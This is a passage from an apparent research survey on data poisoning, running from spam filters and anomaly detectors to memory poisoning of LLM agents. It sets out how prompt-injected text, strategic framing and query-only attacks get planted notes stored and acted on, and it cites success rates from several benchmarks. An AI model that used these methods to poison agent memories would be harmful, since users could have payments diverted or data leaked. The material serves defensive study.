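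The limit on the attacker's share does matter at these distances. According to the formula, the closest attack needs 5.5% of the traffic and the furthest needs 15.2%, with 15 of the 20 needing at least 13%. Simulations agreed well with the formula, with the closest attack failing at 4.5% and succeeding at 6%, and the furthest failing at 14% and succeeding at 16%.

Kloft and Laskov argue that generating so much traffic would be exorbitantly expensive on a busy site. That seems right for a site with 100 million legitimate requests a day, where the furthest attack would need about 18 million more. But on a site with 10,000 requests a day, it would need only about 1,800, which a single computer can easily send. The protection comes mostly from the volume of legitimate traffic, so small sites have little protection.

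### What the attacker has to know

These results describe the best possible attack by someone who knows the algorithm, the training data and the current position of the centre throughout. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption by pointing out that someone who can intercept traffic to the same server sees roughly what the detector sees. Their attacker can add data but can't change or delete any, and the detector starts out clean. An attacker who has to guess where the boundary lies will waste some points outside it and place others too far inside, so a real attack should need more points than the formulas suggest.

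The calculation with a limited share also favours the defender by assuming that the average of legitimate traffic never changes. If it never changed, the detector would not need to forget old data. When legitimate traffic drifts towards the hostile request on its own, the attacker has to cause only the rest of the displacement.

An attacker also can't normally know what data will arrive next. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) tests how much this matters. The attacker sees each item as it arrives and may alter it before the learner updates. At every step, the attacker is penalized for the distance between the learner's model and the model the attacker wants, and for how much they altered the item. The attacker plans ahead by using past data to predict future data, makes one change, and then plans again.

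In a small artificial example, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted it to place them at −3 and +3. The attacker's total cost over 500 items, with later costs counting for less, was as follows.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimises only the immediate cost | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead without seeing future data | 1,265 |
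| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

Not knowing the future data added less than 1% to the attacker's cost. On real data, the planning attacker matched the one who knew the future data in all seven cases where it planned 80 steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, when the data come from a finite set, their upper bound on the attacker's disadvantage shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items observed, so observing four times as many items halves the bound.

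The attackers who planned ahead made large changes at the start to move the model quickly towards the target, then small ones to keep it there. The attacker's effort divides the same way, into an initial push and upkeep, when legitimate data pull a detector's centre back. But Zhang and colleagues' attacker has far more access than a stranger who can only send mail, because it can alter every item in the stream.

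### When to attack

The order of training examples makes no difference to SpamBayes, but it matters for the many online learners that use gradient descent. In gradient descent, each example nudges the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the error on that example. The size of the nudge is the learning rate, which often shrinks over time. Against these learners, an attacker can have more effect with the same number of examples by choosing when to insert them.

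Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied an attacker who may change a limited number of examples in a stream of 400. They used four data sets, including a public collection of spam and legitimate email. In one version, the attacker tried to make the final model as inaccurate as possible, which suits a model used only after training. In the other, the attacker tried to do as much damage as possible throughout the learning process, which fits a spam filter better because people rely on it while it learns.

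When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the attacker did best against the final model by changing examples near the end, because later training would have diluted earlier changes. To harm the models produced during training, the attacker usually had to start early, although spreading the changes out worked better on some data sets. When the learning rate fell quickly, the early examples were the best targets for both goals. These learners were also the most vulnerable, probably because their models depended so heavily on a few initial examples. As a defense, Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using the average of many recent versions of the model instead of the latest one, but they did not test this. Their attacker knew the entire stream in advance, so the results show the most that good timing can achieve.

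The exponential result depends on how much clean data the detector already holds. A detector that keeps every point is in effect a learner with a falling learning rate, because each new point counts for $1/(n+i)$. It is hard to poison late only because it already holds *n* clean points, so it is easiest to poison when it is new. If it starts with ten clean points instead of 1,000, an attacker could move the centre by one radius with as few as 18 attack points.

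### Why a small share isn't always safe

Later theory shows that limiting the attacker's share works only if each item has limited influence. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analysed an attacker who changes the labels in a stream of data rather than the examples. Suppose the learner trains on large batches and the attacker can alter a fraction $\rho$ of each. For a simple linear model, the learner eventually settles at a distance

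$$d = \frac{1}{1 + C/\rho}$$

from the correct model, on a scale where 0 is the correct model and 1 is the attacker's target. Here *C* is the price the attacker puts on altering labels. Controlling only a tenth of each batch has the same effect as making every alteration ten times as expensive.

If the attacker wants every answer reversed, the learner's accuracy collapses once *d* passes 0.5. At a price of *C* = 0.25, an attacker who controls the whole batch reaches *d* = 0.8 and reverses the learner's answers. At the same price, one who controls a tenth of the batch reaches only *d* = 0.29, and the answers stay correct. Margiotta and colleagues found similar collapses in experiments with image classifiers.

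But if alterations cost nothing, *d* is 1 for any share above zero. The model lets the attacker use labels far beyond the true range, so a few altered examples can outweigh many clean ones. Kloft and Laskov's detector prevents this by rejecting any point more than one radius from the centre. Their cap depends on this limit as well as on the attacker's share.

### What applies to a spam filter

SpamBayes has no equivalent of the radius. It trains on whatever users mark as spam, even a dictionary message of 90,000 words. The attacker can therefore exaggerate the messages, though not the labels, and doesn't have to move the filter in small steps. So neither the exponential result nor the cap applies to this kind of filter. With 1% of the messages, an attacker would move the detector's centre by about 0.01 radii, whereas SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

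In both systems, the balance between the attacker's data and legitimate data matters, but only among the data relevant to the target. In the earlier example of a rare word, the attacker supplied only about 1% of all messages but 94% of those containing the word, so the size of the mailbox gave little protection. Whether a large memory protects an agent is a separate question, because an agent that fetches individual notes does not average over its whole memory.

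Forgetting has similar effects on a filter and a detector. Suppose a filter trains each week on the latest 10,000 messages and receives 2,000 a week. The attacker can build up a 1% share with about 100 messages, whatever the filter's age, but those messages drop out after five weeks. Maintaining the share would take about 20 new messages a week. A company that wants to block one bid can stop once the deadline passes, but a spammer who wants users to abandon their filter may have to keep sending messages until they do.

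## How does a stranger's text become an agent's own memory?

A spam filter scores words by a fixed formula, so an attacker can work out in advance what each message will do. An agent's memory offers no such formula, because a language model reads the session, decides what is worth keeping and words the note itself. Yang and colleagues write the memory after session *t* as

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

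where $M_{t-1}$ is the earlier memory and $\tau_t$ is the record of the session, including whatever the agent read. They leave the update *U* unspecified, since memory systems differ. The attacker can get text into $\tau_t$ but can't dictate what *U* makes of it.

### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues sort the ways agents write to long-term memory into four channels, by what triggers the write and who decides its content.

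In the simplest channel, a user explicitly tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it. Strangers can use the same channel through prompt injection, by placing such an instruction in a page that the agent reads.

Many agents also have a standing policy of saving anything relevant or important. The policy is part of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the model receives in every session. Any text the agent reads can then trigger a write if the model judges that it fits the policy. An attacker can get a false statement saved without ordering the agent to save it, as long as the statement looks like useful background. For example, a network guide could present a fraudulent login page as the normal one. Dash and colleagues blame the policies, which are often too vague to exclude such a statement.

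Agents also write to memory when a conversation nears the limit of the context window or when the session ends. The agent condenses the conversation into a summary and stores it, a step known as compaction. The software triggers this step, and the model decides what to include, following a prompt that typically doesn't tell it to separate the user's words from a stranger's. The attacker has some influence over the timing, since long documents fill the window sooner, and over the selection, since a claim that keeps recurring looks important.

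Some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. An unfamiliar workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user can prompt the agent to judge whether the steps are worth keeping and, if so, write them up. If a stranger's file led the agent to take a harmful step during the task, that step can become part of the procedure. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, writes procedures like this and revises them as it uses them. Dash and colleagues warn that in each revision the agent treats any step that ran without an error as proven, which could embed a harmful step more deeply over time. Their experiments include only one later session, so they don't test this.

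The attacker can therefore control what the note says only by including an explicit instruction. Without one, the content depends on the model's judgement. But once the model writes a note, usually nothing checks it before it enters the memory.

### How often two agents stored and used the poison

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. Each case gives the agent an ordinary task, such as handling email or running a script, and places one hostile text in the material for that task. Five kinds of attack have 600 cases each, and a sixth, attacks on procedures, has 240. After the session, a separate language model checks whether any note in the agent's memory carries the attacker's instruction, even if reworded. A new session then opens with a request on a related subject, and the same model checks whether the agent's response reflects the instruction.

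They ran the cases on OpenClaw and Hermes with default memory settings, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw did not write procedures in their setup, so it faced only five kinds of attack. The table gives the write rate, the action rate conditional on writing, and their product, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Acted on, if written | Overall | Hermes: written | Acted on, if written | Overall |
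|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim, stored by compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Fabricated fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Fabricated record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
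| Harmful step in a procedure | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

A higher write rate doesn't always make an attack more successful. OpenClaw stored the waiting command almost four times as often as the explicit one, but the two attacks had nearly the same overall success. Dash and colleagues call the conditional figure "retrieval success", although it measures the agent's behaviour. When a stored note had no effect, we can't tell from this figure whether the agent never fetched the note or fetched it and ignored it.

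Fabricated facts show the largest gap between the agents. The chance of success per attempt is

$$0.0833 \times 0.0593 \approx 0.005 \quad\text{for OpenClaw}, \qquad 0.645 \times 0.4212 \approx 0.27 \quad\text{for Hermes}$$

An attacker would therefore need about 200 attempts per success against OpenClaw and about four against Hermes. If the attempts are independent, a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 600 attempts against OpenClaw and about ten against Hermes. The figure of 200 is rough. If OpenClaw ran each of its 600 fabricated-fact cases once, it stored about 50 of the claims and acted on about three. With so few successes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 70 to about 1,000 attempts per success.

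Even 200 attempts may take an attacker less effort than it seems. The hundred or so messages that poison a spam filter work only if they all reach the same filter. Each attempt on an agent succeeds or fails independently, so an attacker who doesn't mind which victim is affected can send one email to each of 200 people.

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to their design. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it starts condensing its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also places its stored memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned note is always in the model's context. They report that OpenClaw fetched notes only when the model searched for them. But OpenClaw's main memory file loads automatically in direct-message sessions, so its low figure may depend on where the poisoned notes were saved.

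The test conditions made the attack harder in one way and easier in another. In the email, Slack and web cases, the hostile text arrived in a block labelled as external data, and the agent had instructions not to trust it. Real agents may get no such warning, so their write rates could be higher. But the follow-up request always concerned the subject of the poisoned note, which an attacker can't count on.

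The ranking of the two agents may also depend on the model. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on the same two agents, using dubious claims made by the user rather than an attacker. Hermes saved the claim more often than OpenClaw with 13 of the 16 models, in line with MPBench. But the effect on later answers varied widely. With GLM-5.1, answers in the next session relied on the claim in 70% of runs on Hermes and 21% on OpenClaw, while with MiniMax-M2.7 they did so in 37% and 76%. These rates include runs in which the agent saved nothing, so they don't isolate the effect of memory. Still, an attacker who knows only which agent the victim uses knows fairly little about how likely a planted claim is to affect later answers.

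### From direct access to ordinary questions

An earlier study, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), skipped the writing step by assuming that the attacker could insert entries directly into the agent's store, for instance because the store drew on pages that anyone can edit. The user's later request also had to contain a trigger phrase, which was optimised so that the search would find the attacker's entries. With less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, the agent fetched a poisoned entry for 82% of requests containing the phrase, and the whole attack succeeded for 63%. These figures show that poisoning a very small share of entries can be enough to attack a search-based memory, but they don't include the cost of inserting those entries.

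*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed that assumption with an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions and read its answers. The agents in the study store each question with the reasoning that answered it. When a new question arrives, they fetch the three to five most similar records and give them to the model as worked examples.

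The attacker wants the agent to confuse two things, for example by fetching patient B's prescriptions whenever someone asks about patient A. A record can cause this only if it contains the faulty reasoning, which only the agent can write into the store. The attacker therefore asks ordinary questions about patient A and adds a false explanation that connects the two patients. The agent adopts the explanation in its own reasoning and stores the result. The attacker shortens the explanation over successive questions, and the agent fills in the rest because it now retrieves its earlier records as examples. The final record pairs an innocent-looking question with harmful reasoning that the agent wrote itself.

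Dong and colleagues tested an online shopping agent, a hospital-records agent and a question-answering agent, all running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The attacker used 10 to 15 questions for each target. On average, 98.2% of these questions produced the intended record, and the agent then followed the faulty reasoning on 76.8% of later questions about the target. The 76.8% average covers results ranging from 57% on one hospital database to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. It includes all the test questions, whether or not the agent had fetched a poisoned record, so it isn't directly comparable with the conditional rates in MPBench.

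MINJA takes few messages, but the attacker and the victim must share one memory, a situation that Dash and colleagues exclude from their study. Such sharing occurs in workplace assistants that serve a whole team, where the attacker would be a colleague or someone using a colleague's account. Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker could also hijack an account where each user has a separate memory, but the hijacking takes extra work. The tested memory stores also started nearly empty, with at most four records, and took in 30 to 50 questions from other users, so the attacker supplied between a fifth and a quarter of what they held.

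The attacker's questions also reached the memory with little filtering. The hospital and question-answering agents stored every record. The shopping agent stored only records that had satisfied the user, but when the attacker asked the questions, the attacker was that user. Nelson's attack with messages labelled as ham gave the spammer a similar advantage, but it relied on other people's labelling mistakes, whereas an attacker who shares an agent's memory can label the records directly.

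### What the rewriting removes

A spammer's poisoned message keeps its correct spam label and original headers, so someone who later suspects an attack can look up where it came from. A note in an agent's memory may have neither, because the agent can rewrite a stranger's email as a statement about what the user prefers, in the same style as its other notes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this "laundering" because the agent's summary removes the untrusted origin but keeps the content that affects behaviour.

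Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often this happens. They took 50 conversations from existing tests of customer-service agents and inserted seven types of claim into each, making 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but the user stated it in one, while in the other it came from a source with no right to speak for the user, such as a third-party report or a suggestion that the user never accepted. They then had seven models write memories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from widely used memory systems.

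In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims were recorded with more authority than their source allowed, for example when an outside report was stored as a fact about the user. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 8.2% with the source intact, and stored 17.8% with too much authority, or about two-thirds of those they stored.

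Zhan and colleagues tested how losing the source affects what models do later. They gave the models notes with the source removed and a task that depended on those notes. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had never authorised it and in 49.4% of cases where the user had. The notes were identical in both cases, so the models could not tell them apart. When the note's wording preserved its source, the rate of unauthorised actions fell only to 40.5%. Losing the source therefore explains only part of the problem, because models often act on a note even when its wording shows that the user never endorsed it.

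Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. On scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, models rewrote outside text as the user's own history or workflow in 96% to 100% of cases, even when they seldom went on to take the attacker's action. But the models that wrote the memories were small (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and already old, and their instructions asked for helpful notes but didn't mention tracking sources. Rates in current systems are probably closer to the range in Zhan and colleagues' study.

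An agent can distort a claim when writing it to memory even without an attacker. In 38.8% of the runs in Mao and colleagues' experiments, the agent's note made a user's claim sound more certain than the user had, for example by stating an opinion as fact. In 25.0%, the note dropped any sign that the claim came from the user. Summaries generally leave out qualifications to save space, which also helps attackers.

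Some agents discard the record of where text came from before the model summarises it. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined how nine coding agents summarise long conversations. Five of them first convert the conversation into a single block of plain text, so text in a file or web page can pass for the user's words. In tests of these agents' summarising components, the attacker's text entered the summary as an instruction from the user in 87% to 100% of trials. The other four agents record separately who or what produced each message, and the same attack never succeeded against them. Their summaries often still contained the hostile text, but attributed it to the document it came from.

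A better model would not fix those five agents, because the software has already discarded the information. The model does affect whether an agent carries out the planted command after the summary. The agents almost always did so after short conversations, but in about 20% to 40% of runs when the conversation was long enough to fill the context window, although the text still reached the summary every time.

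The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent discards the source of a note when writing it, no later inspection of the wording can recover that source. This adds to the defender's work. An administrator who identifies a poisoned message in a spam filter's training data can delete it and retrain the filter, but an agent's administrator may have to work out which of several hundred ordinary-looking notes came from a stranger, unless the system recorded the source separately.

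### The writing model as gatekeeper

The model that writes the memory arguably helps the defender more than the attacker. SpamBayes learns from whatever users mark as spam, but an agent can leave something out of memory. In MPBench, OpenClaw left out more than nine in ten fabricated facts. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the models omitted 74% of claims that the user had not authorised but only 38.5% of the same claims when the user had stated them, so the omissions were at least partly selective.

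Newer models also save dubious claims less often. Mao and colleagues compared the latest models from four families with their predecessors. The latest ones saved the user's dubious claim in 10% to 30% of runs, compared with 18% to 62% for the older ones. But the latest models' later answers still relied on the claim in 40.8% of runs where the agent had saved it, compared with 16.8% where it had not. Part of that gap may arise because agents tend to save claims they already accept.

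*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which compared a store that keeps text word for word with three memory systems that extract and rewrite it. Each agent started with 2,000 harmless entries. The table shows how often the paper's personal assistant gave the attacker's answer to requests designed to activate the attack. The rates include cases in which the poison never reached the memory.

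| Attack | Stored word for word | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, adapted to work through conversation | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison, designed to survive rewriting | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

LangMem and Mem0 nearly eliminated the two older attacks, and the details of the experiment suggest that they did so by rewording the text, not by keeping harmful content out. On the same personal assistant, both systems stored AgentPoison's text in roughly 60% of attempts, but the later search almost never found it because the rewriting had altered the trigger phrase or stored it separately from the harmful content. When Wang and colleagues submitted the false content without any trigger, the three systems did not recognise it as harmful and stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts across the personal, medical and financial agents. An attack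 designed with rewording in mind also got through.

That adaptation requires the attacker to do some computation beforehand with an embedding model, and the trigger must appear in the user's later request. A stranger who only wants an agent to remember a false fact faces neither requirement, but depends on the user eventually asking about the subject.

A model that judges whether text is worth keeping also responds to how the text is framed, which the attacker controls. Mao and colleagues held each claim fixed and varied only its framing. Hermes saved the claim in 23% of runs when the user offered it as a personal opinion and in 57% when the user presented it as a procedure for future work. OpenClaw saved it in 7% and 77% of runs, respectively. Repeating a word raises its score in a spam filter, but spreading a claim over several turns made little difference to whether these agents saved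 it. Changing the framing had far more effect and takes the attacker no extra effort.

Whether the gatekeeper works also depends on what it has to decide. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent a single hostile email or calendar invitation to office assistants built on five memory systems and four models. Without any special policy, the assistants stored the hostile content about 98% of the time. They acted on it about 60% of the time, a rate the paper describes as measured after retrieval. The 98% write rate is far higher than in MPBench, probably because most of these systems store every interaction by design and leave the model little to decide.

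The researchers then added a model that screened each item before storage. When the only criterion was whether the information might be useful later, DeepSeek-V4-Flash admitted about 80% of the hostile messages, GPT-5.4-mini 97% and Gemini-2.5-Flash nearly all of them, since a false change of address looks as useful as a true one. Adding the source and the possible harm to the criteria reduced the average for those three models to 15%, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B still admitted 77%. The attackers didn't know about this stricter policy or try to get around it, so the 15% figure is optimistic.

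A cautious gatekeeper also keeps out things the user wanted the agent to remember. In Zhan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 mini stored only 13% of the unauthorised claims, but also only 37% of users' own claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 39% and 77% respectively. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 mini on both counts, with 11% and 55%, so a more capable model can ease the trade-off, though it still failed to store nearly half of what users had told it. People use an agent with memory so that they don't have to repeat themselves, so developers have a commercial reason to let more in.

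## How many poisoned entries does it take, and does a fuller memory dilute them?

An agent that saves more of what it reads also collects more legitimate notes. Extra legitimate mail protects a spam filter because the filter calculates each word's score from the whole mailbox, so one more spam message barely changes it. An agent retrieves notes individually, so a single poisoned note among 10,000 has no effect on most requests, but the model reads it in full whenever the search returns it.

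### Competing for five places

Suppose an agent has 10,000 notes, its search returns the top five, and one note gives a false address for a supplier's invoices. The user asks the agent to send that supplier a document. The scores below are invented.

| Note | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|
| Supplier's contract terms | 0.71 |
| False address (poisoned) | 0.68 |
| Last month's invoice | 0.66 |
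| Another supplier's address | 0.52 |
| Holiday dates of the accounts team | 0.40 |
| The other 9,995 notes | below 0.40 |

The poisoned note makes up 0.01% of the memory but 20% of the notes given to the model. Another 90,000 notes about football would not change the 20%, because they would all score below 0.40. Four more notes scoring above 0.68 would push the false address into sixth place, and the agent would not retrieve it. In general, the agent retrieves a poisoned note whenever fewer than *k* other notes score higher for that request.

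Now suppose that *m* legitimate notes cover the same subject, that the poisoned note is as likely as any of them to be the best match, and that everything else scores lower. The chance that the agent retrieves the poisoned note is then

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{k}{m+1}\right)$$

With *k* = 5, the agent is certain to retrieve a single poisoned note if there are four legitimate notes on the subject. The chance falls to 50% with nine legitimate notes and 10% with 49. With five poisoned notes alongside those 49, the chance of retrieving at least one is 40%. The attacker's share of the notes still matters, but only among notes on the same subject. The formula also understates the attacker's chances, since an attacker can word a note to resemble the expected request.

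The focused attack on spam filters is a closer precedent for memory poisoning than the dictionary attack is, because it too depends on the attacker's share of the relevant material rather than of the whole mailbox. Someone poisoning a memory, like the focused attacker, has to guess the subject in advance and does best where the victim has little legitimate material on it. The main difference is that the focused attack took about a hundred messages, while one note may be enough to mislead an agent.

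Pooling doesn't always dilute an attack either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the attack, probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger and so most of the clean documents don't counteract the poisoned ones.

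### How much legitimate material it takes

A few legitimate records on the right subject can make an attack much less likely to succeed. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack, which Dong and colleagues had tested on nearly empty memories. The target was a hospital-records agent that retrieved three past records per question, and the attacker wanted it to confuse two patients. With an empty memory and GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. When the memory started with six correct records, two of them about the patient in question, success fell to about 7%.

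They attribute the drop to competition for the three places. With a small Llama model, the attack's success rate fell from 53% to 0%, although the model still accepted the poisoned instructions almost every time. The correct records may therefore have worked as examples that the model followed instead. The study tested only one pair of patients and one question, and neither model was recent. Its search also ranked records by how few characters differed from the question, which favoured records that mentioned only the right patient.

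Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers more systematically in *EVOMAL*. They studied coding agents that keep a library of small programs and use retrieved ones as examples when writing new ones. The attacker publishes programs containing hostile code, and the attack succeeds when the agent copies that code into a new program and saves it. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 153 tasks.

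| Planted programs | Legitimate programs | Retrieved per task (*k*) | Tasks on which the agent copied hostile code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 5 | 19.6% |
| 2 | 232 | 5 | 21.6% |
| 8 | 232 | 5 | 41.8% |
| 16 | 232 | 5 | 43.1% |
| 8 | 128 | 5 | 44.4% |
| 8 | 64 | 5 | 60.1% |
| 8 | 232 | 3 | 30.7% |
| 8 | 232 | 10 | 43.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the attacker's share of the library matters more than the number of planted programs, but the evidence is mixed. Doubling the planted programs from eight to 16, or cutting the legitimate ones from 232 to 128, roughly doubled the attacker's share but raised the attack's success rate by less than three percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A single planted program, 0.4% of the library, achieved almost half the success rate of eight. Once the search returns a planted program for most tasks, adding more makes little difference.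 The success rate rose clearly only when the legitimate library shrank to about a quarter of its size.

The search method also affects how much competition a poisoned record faces. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, attacked an agent that runs a keyword search and a similarity search and reads the top results of both. They found that a few poisoned records could account for a large fraction of what the agent retrieved on ordinary tasks. In such a system, a poisoned record reaches the model unless legitimate records push it out of the top results of both searches.

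### One poisoned observation, many later tasks

These experiments scored individual requests, but a poisoned note can affect many. Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow one poisoned observation through a series of tasks. It contains 155 task sequences covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each task is a new session, so the attack can carry over only through memory. The attacker's text appears once, at the end of one tool result, usually in the first session. The attacker's goals include a $10 transfer to their own account and an email the user never requested.

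The researchers ran the sequences on five memory systems. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of facts, and Mem0 extracts separate facts. Memora links its extracted facts to the original sessions. Letta keeps a small "core" memory that is always in the model's context and a larger searchable store. The results below are for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one domain. All columns except the last are for plain attack text.

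| Memory system | Stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected | Sequences affected, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% | 67% |

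A sequence counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. Plain text affected 15% to 46% of sequences, and optimised text affected 30% to 71%.

Retrieval varied far more than storage. Graphiti stored the attack almost every time, but its search returns extracted facts rather than the original text. In one banking sequence that the researchers inspected, it had stored the attacker's exact words, but the facts it returned didn't include them. When Mem0 didn't retrieve the attack, it usually hadn't stored it. Its 57% retrieval rate is calculated over all sequences, including those in which it never stored the attack, so it must have retrieved most of what it stored.

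Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, optimised the text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and the results of practice tasks. The attacker therefore has to know which memory system the victim uses and pay for the computing. The revisions mostly changed what the agent did after retrieving the text. In Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of retrievals in which the agent acted on the text rose from 24% to 64%. The same text also worked on three other models, though not equally well. In Letta, it affected 46% of later tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna but only 5% with GPT-5.4-mini.

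Agents often retrieve a poisoned note without it influencing their decisions. *MemSecBench* (2026) also found this when it averaged results over 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. About 84% of the attacks passed the benchmark's checks on writing to memory and 76% reached the model in a later session, but only 54% influenced the agent's decisions, and 50% went on to cause the intended harm.

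The subject of a later task affects both whether the memory system retrieves the attack and whether the agent acts on it. In 31 MemoryDojo sequences that mixed the four domains, A-MEM retrieved the attack in 82% of later tasks in the attacker's chosen domain and 66% of those in other domains. When A-MEM retrieved the attack, the agent acted on it in 27% of tasks in the chosen domain and 5% of those in other domains. Across the five systems, agents acted on retrieved attacks in 27% to 66% of tasks in the chosen domain and 0% to 12% of those in other domains. An attacker who wants to divert a payment therefore depends on the user asking for something related to payments.

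### After 48 ordinary conversations

MemoryDojo also tests a fuller memory directly, by giving the agent a history of about 48 harmless conversations, around 500 messages, before the first task in each of the 31 mixed sequences. It tests each sequence with four attack goals, giving 124 runs per system. Each cell below shows the result without the history, then with it.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the attack | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected |
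|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% → 38% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 47% → 31% |
| Graphiti | 13% → 5% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25% → 13% |
| Letta | 56% → 8% | 14.3% → 0% | 38% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% → 19% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32% → 22% |
| Memora | 74% → 44% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60% → 45% |

The history reduced the share of later tasks affected to between 0% and about 5%, but 45% of Memora's sequences still had at least one affected task, because an average of about 21 tasks followed the poisoned one. If every task in Memora had carried an independent 5.3% risk, about 59% of the sequences would have been affected. The actual figure was lower because the affected tasks clustered, with roughly two and a half per affected sequence.

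The per-task rate better indicates how often an agent will mishandle a given request, and the total damage when each success does a little harm. The per-sequence rate matters more when one success is enough, as with a stolen password. That rate also depends on how long the agent stays in use, so a rate measured over sequences of 5 to 60 tasks may understate the risk for an assistant that handles thousands.

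Yang and colleagues don't state whether the mixed sequences used plain or optimised text, but their results suggest it was optimised. In Letta, the agent acted on 66% of the attacks it retrieved in the chosen domain, compared with 64% for optimised text and 24% for plain text in the single-domain test. Most of the other systems show the same pattern less clearly, though A-MEM's figure is closer to its plain result. If the text was optimised, a plain attack on a well-filled memory would probably succeed less often than the table suggests.

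The history consisted of general conversations, such as a request for documentary recommendations. These can crowd out a note about bank transfers, probably because a search for the top *k* notes returns *k* notes even when none of them fits. In a nearly empty memory, the search returns the poisoned note even for requests it barely matches, and almost any other note can displace it for those requests. If this explanation is right, general history should give less protection for requests about the attacker's own subject, but the results with history combine the domains.

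Letta's result seems to have a different cause. Letta still stored the attack in 96% of runs, but probably rarely in the core memory, which is always in the model's context. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories changed what Letta moved into core memory and how it summarised that material.

Letta and A-MEM were also easier to poison when their memories were new, like the detector that kept all its data. When the researchers waited until halfway through the single-domain sequences to insert optimised text, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% in Letta and from 44% to 32% in A-MEM. In Mem0 it rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. Mem0 retrieves 20 facts at a time, so the inserted text may have faced little competition for retrieval even at the halfway point.

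### From a stored note to an action

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) reported in *Hidden in Memory* that GPT-5.5 stored false memories in 99.8% of attempts for one type of goal. The study's later stages give a better idea of the risk than this write rate does.

The attacker controls one document that the user asks an assistant to read, and wants the assistant to store a false statement about the user. The researchers prepared 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a preference for some brand, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where to upload exported files. They used language models to develop one attack text over about 200 rounds of trial and revision. An attacker would do this work once and could then use the text with any document.

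For 400 of the false memories, the researchers tested what happened in a new conversation without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory, and the table covers only that half. It shows results for conversation goals before the slash and action goals after it. The assistants wrote their own memories, and a separate model chose which ones to retrieve.

| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | All three stages |
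|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 97.0% | 94% / 98% | 42% / 83% | 41% / 63% |
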